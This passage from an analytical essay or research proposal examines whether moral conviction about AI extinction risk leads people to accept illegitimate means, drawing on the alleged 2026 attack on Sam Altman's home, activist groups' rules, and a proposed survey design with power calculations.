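Stop AI, a smaller group based in the San Francisco area, combines nonviolence with civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. Stop AI counts damage to property as violence, so its rules forbid sabotage as well as assault. One reason to define violence this broadly is that damaging property can easily injure people, since an arsonist can't be sure that a building is empty.

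The two groups therefore disagree only about openly breaking the law without violence. Blocking a door and waiting for the police is closer to principled defiance than to loosened constraint, because the protester breaks one rule for a stated reason and accepts the penalty.

Campaigners also pressed their case lawfully in 2026. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The group Stop the AI Race demonstrated peacefully outside the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026).

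Polls give campaigners some reason to think that lawful methods could succeed. In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. YouGov first told them that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which probably raised the figure. But a movement with close to this much support has a lot to lose from an attack that frightens the public.

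Lawful methods are slow, though, and some people who fear extinction think very little time is left. Zaal suggested that people who see a goal as a duty might turn to risky, hostile protest if no safer way to reach it remained. If he was right, believing that lawful methods have already failed could matter more than the strength of a person's conviction. Nobody has tested this among people who fear AI.

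### Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI and was one of its leaders. In November 2025, the group announced that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said that he had renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI told the police and warned the companies. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices, and Kirchner disappeared.

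These are allegations by his former colleagues, and he was not publicly known to have attacked anyone at an AI company. If they are accurate, his case is evidence that a person can lead a nonviolent group and then abandon its central rule. It is equally evidence about the other members, who presumably shared his fear of extinction but reported him to the police and to the companies they had been trying to shut down.

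### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The first known attack by someone who feared extinction from AI came on 10 April 2026, if the authorities are right about the suspect. They accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of attacking the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The federal complaint names neither Altman nor OpenAI, but Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that both confirmed they were the targets.

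Villalobos (2026) sets out the federal allegations in *Criminal Complaint*. At about 3:37 a.m., Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

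Police also found a three-part document that Moreno-Gama had apparently written. He had emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and he listed names and addresses of what appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He added that if he was going to call on others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman telling him, if he survived, to take that as a divine sign to redeem himself.

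If the document is his, it is strong evidence that he had extinction in mind. It does not show how he came to think that killing was the answer, since thousands of people have written about the same danger without proposing to kill anyone.

The Decoder reports that he joined PauseAI's public chat forum on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In early December he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied by threatening to ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI says that he had no other involvement with the group, and it banned him after the attack.

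Between January and March he published six long posts on the newsletter site Substack. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he described a Warrior who is willing to die and to kill for his ideas, and asked readers to follow the spirit of the Warrior and of another figure, the Martyr. He does not name a target or propose an attack in the excerpts that The Decoder printed.

In the same essay he complained that "a few insecure men at the top" had made a choice on everyone's behalf. This is partly an objection to how the decision was made, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people with moral convictions care only about outcomes. He seems to have thought both that the outcome was catastrophic and that nobody had asked him. But his complaint doesn't show that a say in the decision would have satisfied him. In Bauman and Skitka's experiment, having a voice did not lead people to accept a result they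 thought immoral.

### The charges and the mental-health evidence

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. United States Attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

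The California charges are more serious. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) lists two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and attempted arson. The district attorney said these charges carry 19 years to life in prison.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In Newsday (2026), she described him as having publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. That description seems at least incomplete, given his posts about acting before midnight and about a Warrior who kills.

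He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. His parents had said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems, according to WSLS's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The prosecution countered that he "understood what he believed his mission to be" and carried it out diligently, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*.

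Ward later told the court that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis, Courthouse News reported. She also said he had no criminal history, and asked the judge to release him or set bail at $10,000.

In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack. Police were considering whether he had help, but nobody has shown that he did. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper had found a gun in a hotel room registered to him.

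On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, which lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said afterwards that the defence was not pursuing diversion at that time. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), she also said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. As of early October 2026, neither court appears to have reached a verdict, so the accusations remain unproven.

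Illness and belief can both contribute to an attack like this one. Emily Corner and Paul Gill (2015) found signs of mental illness in about a third of terrorists who acted alone and 3% of those who belonged to terrorist groups. Many of those lone attackers also had a political cause.

The order of events does not settle the matter either. Moreno-Gama was interested in the danger from AI about two years before the attack, and his lawyer says his mental health declined later. Psychosis could have turned an ordinary worry into a plan to kill. His conviction could also have grown stronger over those two years and led him to the same plan, with the illness playing a smaller part. Newspaper reports are not enough to tell which is more likely, though a psychiatrist who examined him might be able to.

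### The dispute over rhetoric

After the attack, some researchers who study extremism argued that apocalyptic rhetoric about AI contributes to violence. Their concern fits J. M. Berger's *Extremism* (2018), which lists existential threat and apocalypse among the crises that extremist movements describe to their followers. But Berger argues that describing a crisis doesn't make a movement extremist unless it also believes that its own people can succeed or survive only through hostile action against another group.

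By this standard, "AI could kill everyone" is a claim about a crisis and "we must attack the people who build it" is extremism. The claim that "a few insecure men" chose extinction for everyone else falls somewhere between the two, because it identifies an enemy but not a course of action. Most warnings about extinction do not name an enemy. Altman himself signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

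Altman also blamed words for the attack, but he first connected it with a critical New Yorker profile of him. In a post, he called the profile "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He also said in the post that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as SFist reported. He later withdrew the word "incendiary".

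Activists reply that it is unfair to blame them for violence they have consistently condemned. They argue that if the danger is real, they must be able to describe it, and an accurate description will be frightening. They also point out that environmentalists have warned of catastrophe for decades, and that the few who turned to sabotage mostly attacked property rather than people. PauseAI adds that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone, without support, if they have no peaceful way to pursue them.

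Some activists say that their critics make violence more likely by insisting that it follows from the belief that AI could cause extinction. They argue that a frightened young man who keeps hearing that a sincere believer would bomb a company might decide to prove his sincerity. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama does mention showing that he is "fully sincere", but there is no evidence that he was answering such a taunt.

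Both sides make causal claims that nobody has tested. The first step of the researchers' claim has some support, because Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral arguments against a technology strengthen people's moral conviction about it. But those experiments did not measure support for violence. PauseAI's claim about peaceful channels is plausible, but Moreno-Gama already had access to such channels, since he had been on the group's own server for two years.

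If warnings about extinction did cause an occasional attack, that would be a good reason to avoid calling individual executives murderers, which adds little to the warning and gives a would-be attacker a target. Such attacks would not make the warnings false or mean that people should stop giving them, since many true statements can provoke a violent person.

### Why a few cases can't show a higher rate

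The number of relevant cases is unclear. In the same week as the attack on Altman's home, someone fired into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre. A note in that case concerned data centres but is not known to have mentioned extinction. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including noise, electricity prices and water use.

Two days after the attack in San Francisco, someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm, and does not mention any connection with AI. A careless list of anti-AI violence from that week could therefore include three attacks, although only one seems to have been related to extinction.

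One attack is very weak evidence of how often people with a conviction become violent, because the number of attacks to expect depends on how many people have the conviction. Nobody has measured how many people have a strong moral conviction about extinction from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in a million attacks somebody for a political cause each year. If 200,000 people have the conviction, that rate would produce 0.2 attacks a year among them, so one attack in a year would be five times the expected number and the conviction would look dangerous. If 5 million people have it, the same rate would produce five attacks a year, so one attack would be a fifth of the expected number and the conviction would look protective.

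An attack could also be due to chance. Even in the smaller group, with no raised risk, there would be at least one attack in about 18% of years. If there were 20 movements of that size, all with the ordinary rate of violence, three or four would have an attack in a typical year. Journalists would write about what was wrong with those movements and not about the other 16 or 17.

The cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama came to public attention because of an alleged assault and a fire. People who are just as convinced but write to their representatives do not make the news. Looking only at people accused of violence therefore cannot show whether conviction makes violence more likely.

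It is also uncertain how far either man had a moral conviction in the sense psychologists measure. Nobody is known to have asked them the usual questions before the events. Moreno-Gama's writings are full of moral language, but so are those of many people who have never hurt anyone, and he may have been ill when he wrote some of his.

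## How to test whether moral conviction about AI risk loosens constraints

Nobody appears to have asked the same people both how much they see extinction from AI as a moral issue and which illegitimate means they would accept to prevent it. The closest study is *End of world beliefs are common*, for which Matthew Billet, Cindel White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults. They measured beliefs about the end of the world, such as how soon it will come and whether humans or a divine force will cause it. They then randomly assigned each person to read about one of five global risks. One was technological risk, which included unregulated AI.

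*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who expected the world to end soon were more willing to support extreme action against the risk, such as spending a massive share of the national budget or imposing martial law. But a government would take these actions, and spending a large budget breaks no rule. Petrova mentions no measure of moral conviction, and only about 280 people would have read about technology. Participants who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were also more willing to support extreme action, which puzzled the researchers but may only reflect careless answers.

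### Probability, stakes and conviction

Surveys about AI risk often use questions that people can agree with for different reasons. One example is a 2023 statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Altman and the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, so agreeing with it doesn't imply that someone thinks building advanced AI is wrong.

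An engineer might think there is a 10% chance of extinction and treat it as a problem to fix, like the risk that a bridge will collapse. Her brother might put the chance at only 1% but have a stronger moral conviction, because he thinks no company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives. Their friend might say 50% but be fairly calm and see the least at stake of the three, because he expects AI systems to replace humanity and live better lives.

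People's view of AI risk can differ from their view of what others ought to do about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

A study should therefore measure the perceived probability of extinction, the perceived stakes and moral conviction separately. It could ask for the probability of extinction by a certain year as a number from 0 to 100. For the stakes, it could ask how many deaths in an ordinary disaster would be as bad as extinction. Someone who cares about future generations might give a figure far above 8 billion. The usual questions about core moral beliefs and right and wrong would measure conviction.

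### What should happen when the estimate falls

If the engineer cares only about expected deaths, her view of a pause in AI development should depend on her estimate of the chance of extinction. She might think that a pause would remove this danger but cause 50 million deaths by delaying new medicines. She should support the pause if she puts the chance of extinction at 10%, because it would save 800 million lives on average, but oppose it at 0.1%, because it would save only 8 million. Her view should change at about 0.6%, where the average number of lives saved equals the number lost to the delay.

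Her brother would still object at 0.1%, because a company would still be risking other people's lives. He would probably stop objecting if the danger disappeared. Someone insensitive to consequences would object even then. To tell the three apart, researchers could ask people whether they would support a pause if the chance were 10%, 1%, 0.1% or zero.

Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers who studied moral opposition to AI, argues in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026) that moralization "makes a person ignore evidence". If it also does so when the issue is extinction, people with strong convictions should give much the same answer at every probability of extinction. But his studies concerned opposition to using AI. They also did not randomly assign moralization, so they can't show that it makes anyone ignore evidence.

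People may also refuse to imagine a probability they don't believe. A better test would survey the same people several times over a year or two and track how their views change when their own estimates of the risk fall. People who respond to probability should become less willing to accept drastic means, while those who are insensitive to consequences should stay as willing as before.

### Building AI as a moral duty

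The theory makes the same prediction about people on the other side. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children" and to the future. In a survey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 32% of American voters agreed with a passage from Andreessen that included this claim, and 31% disagreed.

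The passage also described AI as quite possibly the best thing civilization has created. Someone could agree out of enthusiasm for AI without seeing its development as a duty, so the 32% figure doesn't measure how many people hold this view with moral conviction, though some people probably do. If they believe that AI will cure cancer, a year's delay means millions of deaths to them, and a regulator who causes it may seem as reckless as an AI company seems to the engineer's brother. They should then be more willing than other supporters of AI to excuse a company that hides a bad test result or ignores a court order.

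### Other possible explanations

Even if people who fear extinction were more willing to accept illegitimate means, moral conviction might not be the reason. They might instead be angry at AI companies, or have stopped expecting governments to act. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes people who feel disempowered and have lost faith in the democratic process, and warns that this can lead to violence. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) argues that policymakers should respond to legitimate concerns about AI and not treat them purely as a national security matter.

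Abrams draws on a framework by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence. As Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes it, people adopt AI faster than institutions can adapt, and this closes off legitimate ways to seek redress before those channels can deal with the harm. A man who lost his job to AI and couldn't get anyone to hear his complaint might turn to sabotage without thinking about extinction. This is plausible, but Abrams mainly cites individual attacks and plots, and we can't tell from these how common this reaction is.

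Distrust and anger could also be part of how conviction works. People with strong convictions about assisted suicide trusted the Supreme Court less before it ruled, and anger seems to explain some of the moral mandate effect. If conviction about AI makes people angry and the anger makes them excuse sabotage, conviction is still a cause, but a study that only compared equally angry people would miss this effect.

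A moral conviction that certain means are wrong could also cancel the effect. PauseAI calls acts of violence "fundamentally unacceptable", and a member who sees this as a moral truth should reject an assault however much she fears extinction. But this conviction might not make her any stricter about a misleading leaflet.

Research on other causes suggests further traits to measure. Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, examined predictors of intentions to break the law or use violence for the climate, including collective victimhood, the sense that others have wronged one's group. Snook, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is a meaningless world easier to destroy?*, found in seven studies of activists that those who saw the world as less meaningful had stronger intentions to engage in violent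 extremism. A young person with a bleak view of the world might both moralize AI and accept violence, without either causing the other.

### A possible study

In a first survey, researchers would measure people's estimates of probability and stakes, and their moral convictions about AI, political violence and lying. They would also ask how important, certain, extreme and central people's attitudes to AI are, so they could compare people with equally strong attitudes. The survey would also cover anger, trust in government and the traits above.

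At least a week later, each participant would read one of three messages, chosen at random. For people who want to slow AI down, the moral message would say that companies are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. The nonmoral message would say that a disaster would be hugely expensive and that safeguards are cheap. Both would give the same probability of disaster. The third message would be a neutral description of AI. People who want to speed AI up would read matching messages about lives AI could save or money it could earn.

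The message about extinction may not have much effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Researchers running the experiment should therefore check in a small trial that their moral message raises moral conviction and that their nonmoral one doesn't.

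To test the role of distrust, the researchers would also give half the participants a report that the legislature was about to hold open hearings on AI, and the other half a report that it had refused to hold any. They would leave the legislature's likely decision out of both reports. If distrust explains the acceptance of illegitimate means, the promise of hearings should reduce it. If people with strong convictions care mainly about the outcome, the hearings should make little difference to them. The researchers would tell everyone afterwards that the reports were invented.

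Participants would then rate how acceptable each of these acts is, and how willing they would be to do something similar themselves.

| Means | To slow AI down | To speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair procedure | A legislature bars AI companies from speaking before it votes for a pause | A legislature bars critics of AI from speaking before it votes against a pause |
| Defiance of law | Protesters keep blocking a data centre after a judge orders them to leave | A company keeps training an AI system after a judge orders it to stop |
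| Deceit | A campaigner invents a test result that makes a system look dangerous | A company invents a test result that makes a system look safe |
| Property damage | An activist destroys chips in a data centre | A supporter of AI destroys equipment that inspectors use to monitor one |
| Violence | An activist beats up an AI executive | A supporter of AI beats up the leader of a campaign for a pause |

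Everyone would rate both columns. Researchers could then subtract each person's rating of an act by the other side from their rating of the same act by their own side. Someone who thinks all lying is fairly harmless would score zero, as would a careless respondent who calls everything acceptable. Only people who excuse their own side more would get a positive score.

The acts are specific so that the questions aren't vague. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), by contrast, asked 1,115 Americans the vague question of whether it is ever justified for citizens to break the law to hold their government accountable.

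Researchers could also test whether people lie for their cause. Participants would toss a coin at home, and if they reported heads, the researchers would give $5 to an organization that campaigns for their side of the AI debate. Participants would not gain any money themselves by lying. Some participants, chosen at random, would toss for a children's hospital instead. If people with strong convictions reported more heads than chance would predict for the hospital as well, they would be willing to lie for good causes in general, not just for their side of the AI debate.

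### How many people

A study has 80% power if it would produce a significant result four times out of five when the effect is real. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires about 347 people to detect a correlation of 0.15 and 783 to detect one of 0.10. Correlations this small are realistic, since the registry and Paris studies found correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 between conviction and willingness to take violent action.

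Some of the other tests need more people:

| Test | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Conviction has a correlation of 0.15 with acceptance of violence among people without a strong conviction against violence, and zero among those with one | About 690 in each group |
| 5% of people with strong convictions about AI accept violence, compared with 3% of others | About 1,500 in each group |
| 60% of people with strong convictions report heads, compared with 50% of others | About 390 in each group |

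The second row is a problem because so few people accept violence. In YouGov's poll, only 5% said it is sometimes justified for politicians to call for violence against their enemies. PolitiFact cites three polls from late 2025 in which 79% to 91% of Americans opposed political violence.

The randomized messages are the hardest part because their effect on acceptance of illegitimate means may be small. The moral messages that Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested raised conviction by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of conviction raises acceptance by 0.15 standard deviations, even their most effective message would raise acceptance by only about 0.08. Detecting that would take about 2,300 people for each message. Kodapanakkal and colleagues planned for at least 500 per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.18. A study of that size could therefore find that a moral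 message about AI made no difference even if conviction does matter.

Keeping participants for a second survey should be easier. About 96% of the people in the two-part experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues came back a week later.

### Surveying activists

A survey of the public may include few people with strong convictions about extinction, so researchers should also survey activists. PauseAI and Stop AI are useful to compare because their members fear the same thing but follow different rules. However, the rules may not explain differences between the members, because people who were already willing to break the law may have ended up in the group that allows it. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI's founders had been involved in PauseAI and split from it over civil disobedience.

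Activists also differ less from one another in conviction than members of the public do. If their convictions varied half as much, a correlation of 0.15 would shrink to about 0.08, and detecting it would take nearly 1,400 activists. A sample of a few hundred could still show how many accept each act, if they answered honestly. The survey would have to be anonymous, since admitting a willingness to commit sabotage could get them into trouble. To survey the other side, researchers could recruit employees of AI companies and people who campaign against regulating them.

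### Results that would count against each explanation

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction loosens constraints | Among people with the same estimates of probability and stakes and equally strong attitudes, those with more conviction excuse their own side more | Conviction makes no difference, in a study large enough to detect a small one |
| Conviction about nonviolence cancels the effect | Conviction about AI goes with accepting violence only among people who have no strong conviction against it | The link is just as strong among people who do have one |
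| Anger or distrust explains it | Equally angry and distrustful people excuse their side equally, whatever their conviction, and the promise of a hearing reduces acceptance | Conviction still matters among such people, and the hearing changes nothing |
| People are calculating expected deaths | Acceptance falls when their estimate of the probability falls | Acceptance stays the same |

A study of 783 people that found a correlation of zero could rule out correlations above about 0.07. The same result from 347 people could not rule out 0.10, so the smaller study could support the first explanation but would be too weak to count against it. Researchers can't test the second explanation on violence if almost nobody accepts violence, whatever their convictions. They could still test it on lying, which more people accept, by comparing people with strong and weak convictions.

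A test should also compare people who fear extinction with people who think building AI is a duty. If only those who fear extinction excused their own side's lies and sabotage, moral conviction alone could not explain the difference. The cause might instead be fear, or the experience of campaigning against far richer and more powerful companies.
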